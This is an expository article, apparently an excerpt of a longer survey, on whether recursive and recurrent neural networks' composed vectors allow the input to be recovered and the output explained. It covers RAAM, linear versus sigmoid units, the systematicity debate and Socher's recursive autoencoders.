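# Non-linear composition and interpretability in recursive and recurrent neural networks

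## What it means to recover an input from a composed vector

A neural network that processes language usually represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Recurrent and recursive networks combine the vectors of all the words in a sentence into a single vector by applying one learned function repeatedly. A recurrent network applies the function to the words from left to right, while a recursive network applies it from the bottom up along a tree that shows how the words group into phrases. In their basic forms, both use only the final vector to label, translate or continue the sentence.

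People who study these networks have long asked whether they could recover the sentence from the vector. This is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether they would then understand why the network produced its output.

### From word vectors to a sentence vector

The crudest word vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Networks mostly use shorter vectors, in which every entry contributes to many words and training sets the values. A simple recurrent network combines them with the update

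$$h_t = \tanh(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the $t$-th word, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state, a vector that holds what the network has kept from the earlier words. The square brackets stack the two into one longer vector. Multiplying by the weight matrix $W$ gives weighted sums, $b$ shifts each sum by a constant, and tanh, an S-shaped function, squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The hidden state usually starts at zero, and after the last word it is the vector for the whole sequence.

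Multiplying by $W$ is linear, meaning that its effect on a sum is the sum of its effects on the parts. Tanh is non-linear. For instance, tanh(1) + tanh(1) is about 1.52, while tanh(1 + 1) is about 0.96. Without tanh, the state after any number of steps would be a weighted sum of the inputs, but tanh allows a word's effect on the state to depend on the words before it.

The composition function of a recursive network has almost the same form. *Compositionality for Recursive Neural Networks* (Lewis, 2019) describes a function that stacks two vectors of length $n$, multiplies the stacked vector by an $n \times 2n$ matrix, and applies a squashing function such as tanh. The result has length $n$, so it can serve as an input one level up. For "dragons breathe fire", the network first combines "breathe" with "fire", then combines "dragons" with the result. Lewis also considers a version without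 the squashing function because it fits well with formal theories of grammar, but expects it to perform worse.

Most recurrent networks in practical use add gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives each step. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give equations for the two best-known designs. In the notation above, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) comes to

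$$u_t = \sigma(W_u[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_u), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r)$$

$$c_t = \tanh(W_c[r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c), \qquad h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot c_t$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes numbers into the range between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where an entry of $u_t$ is close to 1, the old value passes through almost unchanged. Where it is close to 0, the candidate $c_t$ replaces it. (Some authors swap the roles of $u_t$ and $1 - u_t$.)

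The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate cell state $c_t$. Its three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have the same form as $u_t$, each with its own weights:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c), \qquad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Collins and his co-authors found that the gates mainly make training easier. Gated and ungated networks could store about the same amount.

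### Ferrone and Zanzotto's claim

In *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of how neural networks represent symbols, Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017) argued that recurrent and recursive networks are not interpretable. They used interpretability to mean "the possibility of decoding distributed representations", that is, recovering the symbols from the vector, and treated it as a matter of degree. A representation is "human-interpretable" if each entry has a meaning, and "decodable" if the entries are obscure but some procedure can turn the vector back into symbols.

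They reached this conclusion because people train these networks for a task such as sentiment analysis, without also training them to keep the input recoverable, and because the networks use non-linear functions. They made an exception for the recursive autoencoder of Richard Socher and colleagues (2011), which has a decoder trained to rebuild the input.

They wrote that the function a recurrent network learns is "basically impossible to analyze or interpret in any way", but said only that the non-linear function in recursive networks makes the final vectors "less interpretable". They didn't test either claim with an experiment.

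The journal version, *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2020), repeats the claim, both reasons and the exception in the same words, but changes the definitions around them. Ferrone and Zanzotto now ask how far one can invert the matrix that turns symbols into vectors, and how far composition is "concatenative", meaning that it sets symbols side by side without altering them, as writing does. Their toy example for the matrix describes each word by its number of vowels, consonants and other characters. "Eats" and "some" both become (2, 2, 0), so nobody can tell them apart from their vectors. For composition, they point out that adding word vectors loses word order, so "a cat swallows a mouse" and "a mouse swallows a cat" get the same vector.

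Concatenation is a stricter requirement than decodability. For example, a compressed file alters every symbol of a text, but the text can still be recovered exactly. The researchers continued to ask whether the structure can be decoded from the vector, so decodability is the fair test of their claim.

By that test, the two reasons are not equally strong, even on the survey's own terms. Both versions of the survey classify ordinary autoencoders as decodable, and the autoencoders they describe can use a sigmoid, which is as non-linear as tanh. If those autoencoders are decodable, non-linearity alone cannot rule out decoding.

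### Taking a sentence apart with a transposed matrix

The non-linearity argument makes more sense next to the model that Ferrone and Zanzotto hold up as potentially "highly interpretable". This additive model has no squashing function. It works on a dependency tree, in which each word hangs from the word that governs it. In "cows eat animal extracts", the words "cows" and "extracts" hang from "eat", and "animal" hangs from "extracts". Each type of link $R$ has two matrices, $A_R$ for the governing word and $B_R$ for whatever hangs from it, and the model adds up the products over all links:

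$$f(T) = \sum_i \left( A_R\, r_T + B_R\, f(C_i) \right)$$

Here $r_T$ is the vector of the word at the top of the tree $T$, and $C_i$ is the $i$-th subtree below it. With VN for the verb–noun link and NN for the noun–noun link, the sentence becomes

$$2A_{VN}\,\mathbf{eat} + B_{VN}\,\mathbf{cows} + B_{VN}A_{NN}\,\mathbf{extracts} + B_{VN}B_{NN}\,\mathbf{animal}$$

The verb counts twice because the formula adds it once per link. The matrices in front of each word act as its address. Ferrone and Zanzotto want the transpose of an address times the address itself to be close to the identity matrix, and the transpose of one address times a different one to be close to zero. Multiplying the sentence vector by $A_{VN}^T$ then removes nearly everything except the verb and returns approximately $2\,\mathbf{eat}$. Multiplying it by $(B_{VN}B_{NN})^T$ returns approximately $\mathbf{animal}$.

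The conditions $A^T A = I$ and $A^T B = 0$ cannot both hold exactly unless $B$ is zero, because the matrices are square and $A^T A = I$ would make $A$ invertible. With approximate conditions, the recovered word vector is noisy, and the reader has to look up the closest match in a list of known words. Ferrone and Zanzotto also concede that matrices learned from data do not generally have the property. Matrices that do have it must be constructed, for example from random projections.

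The model also loses information for a reason unrelated to non-linearity. It applies the same matrix $B_{VN}$ to both the subject and the object of a verb. If we ignore the verb ending, "cows eat grass" and "grass eats cows" both come to $2A_{VN}\,\mathbf{eat} + B_{VN}\,\mathbf{cows} + B_{VN}\,\mathbf{grass}$, so no method can recover from this vector which noun was the subject. Separate matrices for subject and object would fix this.

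With a tanh around each step, a phrase becomes $p = \tanh(A\,\mathbf{eat} + B q)$, where $q$ is the rest of the phrase. Multiplying by $A^T$ no longer separates the verb from the rest, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. For example, if the verb adds 1 to an entry before the tanh, it raises the result from 0 to 0.76 when the rest of the phrase adds nothing there, but only from 0.964 to 0.995 when the rest adds 2. Because the verb's effect depends on the rest of the phrase, no fixed matrix can correct for it.

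A reader could undo the tanh with its inverse, then multiply by the transpose. At the top of the tree, this works as well as it did in the additive model. One level down it is less reliable, because the recovered $q$ is already noisy and the inverse magnifies noise. For values near 0.99, the inverse multiplies small errors by about 50, and at 1 and beyond it has no finite value. Non-linearity therefore prevents extraction by a single matrix and makes step-by-step extraction fragile, but this does not show that the words are gone.

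### A small network that keeps everything, and what makes it fail

The smallest possible recurrent network shows how little non-linearity settles by itself. Give it one hidden unit, inputs that are 0 or 1, and the update $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting from zero. Nobody has trained it to remember anything. After three inputs its state is one of eight numbers:

| Inputs, first to last | 0,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 0,1,0 | 1,1,0 | 0,0,1 | 1,0,1 | 0,1,1 | 1,1,1 |
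| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final state | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.363 | 0.414 | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

All eight final states differ, and anyone who knows the weights can work backwards to the inputs. For example, undoing the tanh on 0.828 gives 1.182. The previous state lay between 0 and 1, so it contributed less than 0.5, and the last input must have been 1. That leaves 0.182, which puts the previous state at 0.363. Repeating the step gives an input of 0 and then an input of 1, so the sequence was 1, 0, 1. This works for sequences of any length if the arithmetic is exact and the reader knows how many inputs there were.

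Real hidden units can't do exact arithmetic because they have a limited number of bits. A state of $N$ units with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{Nb}$ values, so it holds at most $Nb$ bits of information. A random token from a vocabulary of 30 carries $\log_2 30 \approx 4.91$ bits, so a state of 64 units at 16 bits, or 1,024 bits in total, can hold at most 208 such tokens. This limit applies to every composition function, linear or not, but short inputs fall well below it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained 64-unit GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. Nine tokens need about 44 bits, and the networks repeated 97% of the test sequences perfectly.

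Trained networks tend to fall far short of the ceiling. In *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to memorise random sequences over eight possible tokens and output them in reverse. On 50-token sequences, an LSTM with 32 units got 21.5 tokens right on average, compared with about 6 by guessing. At 32 bits per unit, its state could in principle have held 341 tokens. Collins and colleagues measured capacity differently, by training networks to reproduce a vector of random real numbers some steps after seeing it. Every design they tried needed at least as many hidden units as the vector had entries, which implies a capacity of roughly one number per unit. Both teams trained their networks specifically for memory, and a network trained for something else is less likely to do as well.

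The shape of tanh can cause information loss where the function saturates. tanh(4) is about 0.99933 and tanh(5) is about 0.99991, and in exact arithmetic the inverse function recovers 4 and 5. But if the results are stored in steps of 1/128, both round to 1, as does the tanh of anything above about 3.12, and no later computation can distinguish those inputs.

The one-unit network has a milder form of this problem. With values stored in steps of 1/128, the sequences 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 both end at 114/128, although the 129 levels between 0 and 1 could in principle distinguish all sequences of seven inputs. Without the tanh, the same update would store the inputs as binary digits and keep eight of them at the same step size, over a range twice as wide. Linear updates can also lose information. MacKay and colleagues point out that in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in equal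 steps, multiplying a hidden unit by 1/2 discards its last bit.

The remaining obstacle is the training objective. A sentiment classifier learns by minimising a loss such as $-\log p(\text{correct label} \mid h_T)$, where $h_T$ is the final state. If two reviews are both positive, mapping them to the same vector doesn't increase this loss. An autoencoder with encoder $\eta$ and decoder $\delta$ instead minimises $\lVert x - \delta(\eta(x)) \rVert^2$, which increases whenever different inputs are mapped to the same vector. This is the stronger of Ferrone and Zanzotto's two reasons, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. A task loss doesn't penalise discarding the input, but by itself it doesn't reward it either, so one has to measure what a task-trained network keeps.

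### Injective, decodable, linearly decodable, faithfully explained

"Can you recover the input?" turns out to be several questions, and a network can pass one and fail the next.

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, that is, if $s \neq s'$ implies $r(s) \neq r(s')$. Whether a composition function is injective depends on which inputs one counts. A function that turns $2n$ numbers into $n$ cannot be injective over all real vectors, because its matrix must send some different pairs to the same result. With $n = 1$ and both weights equal to 1, for example, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4) both give 5. But sentences occupy only scattered points in that space, so the function can still give different sentences different outputs.

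*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the design behind current language models, different prompts lead to different final states with probability one over the random starting weights, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. The result holds even though transformers contain parts that are not injective over real vectors and are trained for a task, predicting the next token. The proof assumes smooth functions and real-number arithmetic, and the paper notes that rounding to fewer bits can create collisions. The proof does not cover recurrent networks, but it counts against the idea that non-linearity combined with task training must destroy the input.

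If a map is injective, each vector comes from only one input, but there may be no practical way to find that input. A vector is decodable only if somebody has a procedure that recovers the input in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with the standard example of encryption, where an intercepted message may fully determine the enemy's plans and still be useless to a reader with limited computing power. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$, as how much seeing the vector improves the best prediction any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can make. With no limit on the readers, this equals the classical measure, mutual information.

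The same gap exists in language models. Nikolaou and colleagues recover exact prompts from the hidden states at every position, but leave an efficient method that uses only the final state to future work. Even with every position available, recovery depends on the amount of search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, and 97.5% with twice the optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

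Linear decodability is a narrower condition still. The reader may only compare a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold or with other such sums. Ferrone and Zanzotto's transposed matrix is a reader of this type. In the table above, the last input is linearly decodable, because every state that ends in 1 lies above 0.6 and every state that ends in 0 lies below it. The first input is not linearly decodable, because it alternates between 0 and 1 going up the list of states, so no threshold separates the two cases, even though working backwards recovers it every time. In the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a highly non-linear code can contain a lot of total information but little that a restricted reader can use.

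Csordás and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. A linear probe could not recover the stored sequence from the final state of a 64-unit GRU, and neither could a small feed-forward network that predicted all the tokens at once. The sequence could be recovered by a probe that predicted one token at a time and took each prediction as input for the next. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the state has lost the information.

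Recovering the input from the vector doesn't explain the output, because it doesn't show which parts of the input the network used or how. A faithful explanation matches the computation the network actually performs. The usual test is to change the hidden state in the way the explanation specifies and check whether the output changes as predicted. An explanation can pass this test even when the input can't be recovered. For example, a network that tracks only whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones keeps a single bit of a long sequence, yet one can explain its answer completely. In other cases, people can recover every word from the state but don't know what the network does with them. Each of the ten cases ahead, from Jordan Pollack's tree memories of 1988 to the language models of 2026, therefore needs four separate judgments: whether the map is injective, whether anyone can decode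 the vector, whether a linear reader is enough, and whether anyone has a faithful explanation of the output.

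## Recursive auto-associative memory, with non-linear and with linear units

Recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), the oldest of the ten cases, is a neural network that packs a tree into a fixed-length vector and unpacks it again. Jordan Pollack presented it in 1988. It began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published the same year. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. They argued that neural networks could account for it only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine.

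RAAM tests Ferrone and Zanzotto's non-linearity argument on its own, because its units are non-linear but its training rewards nothing except recovering the input. (Socher's recursive autoencoder, which they exempted, follows the same basic design.)

### Packing and unpacking a small tree

The network has two halves. The compressor is an ordinary composition function, which turns two vectors of length $k$ into one, and the reconstructor turns one back into two. In the notation of Voegtlin and Dominey (2005), in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, the compressor computes

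$$w = h(Ll + Rr)$$

Here $l$ and $r$ are the vectors of the left and right subtrees, $L$ and $R$ are $k \times k$ weight matrices, and $h$ is a sigmoid, whose outputs in Pollack's network lie between 0 and 1.

The phrase "the old house" can be written as the tree (D (A N)), where D stands for a determiner, A for an adjective and N for a noun. Pollack used these word classes instead of individual words, and gave each class a vector of ten entries, with a 1 in one of the first five places and zeros elsewhere. The compressor first combines A and N into a code of ten numbers, $r_{AN}$, then combines D with $r_{AN}$ into another ten numbers, $r_{DAN}$, which represent the whole tree.

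The reconstructor unpacks the tree by turning $r_{DAN}$ into approximate copies of D and $r_{AN}$. It then takes the copy of $r_{AN}$ as input and returns approximate copies of A and N.

Words and phrases are both represented by ten numbers, so the reconstructor needs a "terminal test" to detect when it has reached a word. Voegtlin and Dominey measure the distance from the decoded vector to each word's vector and stop if any distance is below a threshold $\theta$. If the threshold is too low, the reconstructor may miss a word and keep unpacking it, possibly forever, and if it is too high, the reconstructor may mistake a phrase for a word and lose everything below it in the tree. *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* discusses the test among the problems that had confined RAAM to relatively small sets of trees.

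Pollack (1988), in *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*, trained both halves together by back-propagation, which traces output errors back through a network to adjust its weights. The tree (D (A N)) supplies two training examples, the pair A and N and the pair D and $r_{AN}$, which the network must reproduce. The network itself produces the code $r_{AN}$, so this code changes whenever the weights change. Pollack therefore kept the learning rate low so that shifts in the codes would not cancel the progress made by adjusting the weights.

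Pollack had no proof that training would converge. He argued that because the word vectors never change, the codes for two-word phrases should settle first, then the codes built from them, and so on up the tree. Training never runs the reconstructor on its own output, so he relied on each reconstructed code being close enough to the original for the next step to work. He required phrase codes to be reconstructed to within 0.05 of their targets on every unit, but allowed words an error of 0.2, because an error in a phrase code affects everything below it.

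The reconstructor has a single layer, so each output is a weighted sum of the code's entries passed through the sigmoid. The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold on the output can be replaced by one on the weighted sum. The words directly below the root are therefore linearly decodable in any tree that unpacks correctly. To reach words further down, the reconstructor must be applied repeatedly, with a non-linear step each time.

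### What Pollack's network could store

Pollack trained a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 20 outputs on seven trees from a small grammar. The longest was ((D (A N)) (V (P (D N)))), which fits "the old dog slept on the mat". The seven trees and the phrases inside them make up 15 distinct structures, and the network learned to encode and decode all of them. Phrases of the same type received similar codes, although nobody had labelled them by type. For example, the third entry of the code seemed to separate sentences from everything else.

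Pollack then tested which other trees the network could handle. He started with a pool of the five word classes, joined every pair, and added a pair to the pool if the network reconstructed both halves within tolerance. He then repeated the process with the larger pool. In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, Pollack reported 32 new trees. Voegtlin and Dominey count 31 in his 1990 journal article and describe 12 of them as ungrammatical. Pollack called many of the new trees "silly", but one of the better ones, ((D (A N)) (V (D N))), puts a familiar noun phrase into a new sentence, as in "the old dog chased the cat".

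A general memory for trees ought to hold ungrammatical trees too, so their presence is not a failure of recovery. The low total is more of a problem, because five word classes allow 3,400 different binary trees with two to four words, and Pollack's network could store 46 trees of any size, including the 15 from training. Pollack conceded that systematicity was "not settled". He thought it might need better activation functions, better training sets or larger networks, and accepted that RAAM might never achieve it.

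The network recovered the trees it was trained on even with non-linear units, but those units could still be why it recovered so few others.

### Replacing the sigmoid with linear units

Voegtlin and Dominey removed the sigmoid and used the compressor's own matrices, transposed, as the reconstructor:

$$w = Ll + Rr, \qquad \bar{l} = L^T w, \qquad \bar{r} = R^T w$$

Ferrone and Zanzotto's additive model uses the same kind of reader, but a RAAM only has to return the pairs that occur. Two stacked vectors have $2k$ entries and the code has only $k$, but unpacking can still be exact if all the pairs that occur lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $2k$-dimensional space.

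To find a suitable slice, Voegtlin and Dominey used Oja's rule, which changes the weights by

$$\Delta L_{ij} = \eta\, w_i \Big( l_j - \sum_m L_{mj} w_m \Big)$$

and changes $R$ in the same way. The bracket is the part of $l_j$ that the reconstruction still misses, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. On fixed data, the rule finds the directions in which the data vary most, known as the principal components. Here the data include the network's own codes, so the target moves during training, as it did for Pollack.

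A small hand-built network shows how this works. Let D, A and N have a 1 in the first, second and third of five places. The first three entries of every code are 0, and the other two are

$$w_4 = \frac{l_2 + r_3}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_5 = \frac{l_1 + \sqrt{2}\, r_4}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The phrase (A N) then has the code (0, 0, 0, 1.41, 0), and (D (A N)) has the code (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.73). The transposed matrices decode the second code exactly into D and the code for (A N), then decode the code for (A N) exactly into A and N.

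These weights incorrectly decode the phrase (D N), whose code is (0, 0, 0, 0.71, 0.58). The decoded left half is (0.33, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which is closer to A than to D, and the right half is closest to N. With a threshold of 0.7, the network returns (A N), replacing a new phrase with a familiar one. The code for (D N) differs from the other two, so it still contains the information needed to identify the phrase, but this decoder does not recover it correctly.

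Voegtlin and Dominey also argue that linear units are the right choice for additive codes. Suppose $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ are the vectors for two features of a tree, before compression, and the vector for both features together is their sum, $R(a) + R(b)$. The compressor $f$ turns $R(a)$ into the code $r(a) = f(R(a))$. Codes serve as inputs one level up, so they should add in the same way. This gives

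$$f(R(a) + R(b)) = f(R(a)) + f(R(b))$$

For designers to be free to choose any word vectors, the equation must hold for all vectors. If $f$ is continuous, it must then be linear, which rules out the sigmoid.

The argument is sound but depends on representing combinations of features as sums. Voegtlin and Dominey state that a RAAM with non-linear units can still work and represent objects by combining features. They show that it cannot combine them by plain addition, which leaves open how many trees it can store.

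### Why the linear network stored more

To compare capacities, Voegtlin and Dominey repeated Pollack's experiment with both kinds of network, then trained both on a larger set of 14 phrases. The table gives the highest number of structures each network could encode and decode:

| Network | After training on 7 phrases | After training on 14 phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid units, back-propagation | 122 | 160 |
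| Linear units, Oja's rule | 1,989 | 15,988 |

With 14 training phrases, the linear network stored about 100 times as many structures as the non-linear one. Those phrases all had six words and at most five levels, but the linear network could store phrases of up to 46 words and ten levels.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of non-linearity, because the learning rule changed along with the units. Voegtlin and Dominey tested neither a linear network trained by back-propagation nor a non-linear network with transposed weights in its reconstructor. They also trained the linear network for 3,000 iterations and the non-linear one for 300, and the best threshold differed (0.90 and 1.05 in the 7-phrase experiment). These choices let each network perform near its best, so they favoured neither, but they add to the differences between the two. Voegtlin and Dominey called RAAM's modest capacity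 an artefact of "the learning method employed".

Their data on longer training support that diagnosis. Averaged over 25 random starting points, the non-linear network's capacity peaked at around 300 iterations. With much longer training it dropped back to 15, the number of structures in the training set, while the error on those structures kept falling. The network was overfitting, improving on its training examples at the expense of new ones. The sigmoid alone cannot explain the decline, because the units were non-linear throughout. The linear network's average capacity rose to about 2,000 and stayed there.

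The linear system also has a non-linear step at the end, because the terminal test accepts any vector within a threshold distance of a word. With 10 units, the linear network could not decode even its training set at thresholds below 0.34. With 12 units and a threshold of 0.00001, it could store 34 structures, 15 from training and 19 new ones. Much of the gain in the table therefore depends on a loose threshold, which compensates for information lost in compression.

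The near-exact network is still useful, because Voegtlin and Dominey could explain what it stored. It needed only 12 units for 15 structures because three of the structures are sums and differences of the others. For example,

$$(A\,(A\,N)) = (D\,(A\,N)) - (D\,N) + (A\,N)$$

D − D + A leaves A on the left branch, and (A N) − N + N leaves (A N) on the right. Because compression is linear, the codes satisfy the same equation as the trees. All 19 new structures were combinations of this kind, and the network could store every valid combination of trained structures.

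The same algebra helps explain the order in which a larger linear network learned new combinations. Suppose it has been trained on the verb-first phrases "loved John Pat", "loved John Mary", "loved man Mary" and "saw man Mary". "Loved man Pat" is the first phrase minus the second plus the third, and its reconstruction error combines their errors in the same way. "Saw man Pat" can also be built from the training phrases, but fewer of its errors cancel because Pat has never appeared with "saw". In a test on the verbs "loved" and "ate", the network could store new combinations of a verb with its usual nouns after about 15 passes through the training set. Combinations that moved nouns between verbs took about 50 passes to reach 80%.

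We can therefore partly explain which trees the linear network can store and why. For his non-linear network, Pollack could say only that certain entries of the codes seemed to correspond to certain types of phrase.

### Whether parts that are not in the vector can do anything

Pollack described his codes as "compositional in the strictest sense", which the philosopher Tim van Gelder thought somewhat misleading. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) calls composition concatenative if the whole literally contains its parts, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains a "P". He calls it functional if general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, whether or not the whole contains them.

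His example uses Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as whole numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$. We can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, even though neither digit appears in the written numeral "1944".

RAAM codes are compositional only in the functional sense, so they would fail the concatenation test that Ferrone and Zanzotto adopted in 2020. Functional composition is close to decodability, but it also requires a reliable way to build the code.

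Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin did not think this was enough. Their paper *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, was a reply to Paul Smolensky, who had proposed building vectors for trees out of tensor products, but their objection applies to RAAM as well. When a conventional program deduces P from "P&Q", the formula contains a "P" on which the program can act. They argued that if a vector contains no such part, the part cannot cause anything the network does. Being able to compute "John" from the vector does not show that the network's behaviour depends on "John".

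This is a fair objection to treating recovery as explanation. David Chalmers agreed that a network that had to unpack every sentence before working on it would essentially implement conventional symbol processing, and he set out to show that a network could transform the codes directly. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1992), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, call such an operation holistic and contrast it with the programming language Lisp, where a program must strip off the first three items of a list before it can examine the fourth.

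In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) summarises the experiment, which he first published in 1990. He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each of the three positions had five possible words, which gave 125 sentences of each type. His RAAM had 39 inputs, 13 hidden units and 39 outputs, and combined three vectors at a time. He trained it until it could encode and decode all 250 sentences.

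Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive form. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs, then gave it the codes of the other 50 active sentences and decoded its outputs with the RAAM. All 50 decoded to the correct passive sentences. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, also reached 100% accuracy.

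The second network's perfect results on 50 new sentences rule out a simple lookup table, so it was using the structure of the sentences in some form. The results also count against the claim that this kind of processing requires explicit copies of the parts. Pollack had already obtained a similar result on a smaller scale. He trained a network on 12 of the 16 possible pairs to turn the code for "X loved Y" into the code for "Y loved X", and it was right on the other four.

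Chalmers's test was still narrow. He chose the 75 training sentences at random from the 125, so every name had almost certainly appeared as both subject and object during training, and the network never had to handle a name in a new role. The RAAM had also been trained on all the test sentences, so only the transformation was new. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that Chalmers's RAAM generalised poorly when trained on only a sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this mainly to his choice of word vectors and reports 100% generalisation on his original sentences.

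Voegtlin and Dominey also found that the choice of word vectors affected how much the non-linear RAAM could store. Pollack's word vectors marked which words referred to humans, which were verbs, and so on. With those vectors, both the linear and the non-linear RAAM could store all 16 combinations of "loved" with four human nouns. When the vectors didn't mark such categories, the linear network still stored all 16 at a threshold of 0.7, but the non-linear one stored only half.

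Chalmers also did not report what the 13 hidden units of his second network compute. They might partly separate subject from object before recombining them, or do something quite different. He showed that the codes contain usable structure, but not how the network uses it. He could have tested this by intervening on the part of a code thought to represent the subject.

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated a network like this and had a second objection. They held that minds are systematic as a matter of law, and that showing a network can be systematic is not enough, because people could just as easily wire one that isn't. Chalmers replied that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either. In his view, supporters of neural networks needed to identify a property that makes a network systematic, then explain why normal development produces networks with that property. He thought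 they had done the first but not the second.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the models built since 1988 met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and Fodor was still arguing against Smolensky's vectors in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the single holistic step with a sequence of explicit tree operations. A network learns to choose the sequence, and an interpreter carries it out as matrix operations.

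Chrisman's *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation* pointed out that Chalmers's method has a drawback, because the RAAM learns its codes without regard to the task that another network will later perform on them. Ferrone and Zanzotto had the opposite concern, that codes learned for a task would not preserve the input.

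## Recursive networks for sentences: trained to classify or to reconstruct

Between 2011 and 2013, Richard Socher and co-authors at Stanford University trained recursive networks on real English text to reconstruct it, classify it or do both. Because these networks have closely related composition functions, comparing them is a way to test Ferrone and Zanzotto's other argument, that training for a task makes the input unrecoverable.

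### Rebuilding two children or every word

Socher, Huang and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Pooling and Unfolding Recursive Autoencoders for Paraphrase Detection*, compared two recursive autoencoders. Both follow Pollack's design, but take their word vectors from a network trained on a large body of text. The standard version combines two child vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ into a parent $p$, then tries to get them back:

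$$p = \tanh(W_e[c_1, c_2] + b_e), \qquad [c_1', c_2'] = \tanh(W_d\,p + b_d)$$

Training reduces the squared distance between $[c_1, c_2]$ and $[c_1', c_2']$, summed over all the nodes of the tree.

In "the old house", a parser groups "old" with "house", and the network turns their vectors $x_2$ and $x_3$ into a phrase vector $y_1$. It then combines $x_1$, the vector for "the", with $y_1$ to get $y_2$. At $y_2$ the decoder only has to reconstruct $x_1$ and $y_1$, and nothing checks whether the reconstructed $y_1$ can still be decoded into "old" and "house". Because the network produces $y_1$ itself, it can also reduce the error by making $y_1$ very small. To prevent this, Socher and colleagues rescaled every parent vector to length one.

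The unfolding version decodes all the way down to the words and measures the error there:

$$[x_1', y_1'] = \tanh(W_d\,y_2 + b_d), \qquad [x_2', x_3'] = \tanh(W_d\,y_1' + b_d)$$

The error at $y_2$ is now the squared distance between $[x_1, x_2, x_3]$ and $[x_1', x_2', x_3']$. Shrinking $y_1$ no longer lowers the error, and the decoder now trains on its own imperfect output, which it never did in Pollack's procedure.

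They trained the networks on 150,000 newspaper sentences with vectors of 100 entries. To test recovery, they decoded phrase vectors and looked up the nearest word to each result. These are some of the unfolding network's attempts:

| Phrase | Words | Decoded phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the safety of a flight | 5 | unchanged |
| the agreement it made with Malaysia | 6 | unchanged |
| English premier division club | 4 | Irish presidency division club |
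| enforcement of the economic embargo | 5 | enforcement of the national embargo |
| the full bloom of their young lives | 7 | the lower bloom of their democratic lives |
| a pocket knife was found in his suitcase in the plane's cargo hold | 13 | a bomb corpse was found in the mission in the Irish car language case |

The unfolding network recovered almost all phrases of two or three words and many phrases of up to five. As phrases got longer than that, it returned more wrong words, though usually of the right part of speech. The standard autoencoder did well only on two-word phrases, and a baseline that averaged the two child vectors at each node could not recover any words.

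Even the successful reconstructions were made easier by giving the decoder the original parse tree. The vector did not have to encode the number of words or their grouping, whereas Pollack's decoder had to determine both using its terminal test.

Socher and colleagues then used the vectors to detect paraphrases in 5,801 pairs of news sentences that people had labeled as paraphrases or not. They measured the distance from every word and phrase in one sentence to every word and phrase in the other. They reduced this table to a 15-by-15 grid by keeping the smallest value in each region. They then gave the grid to a classifier, along with a few hand-made features, such as whether both sentences contained the same numbers.

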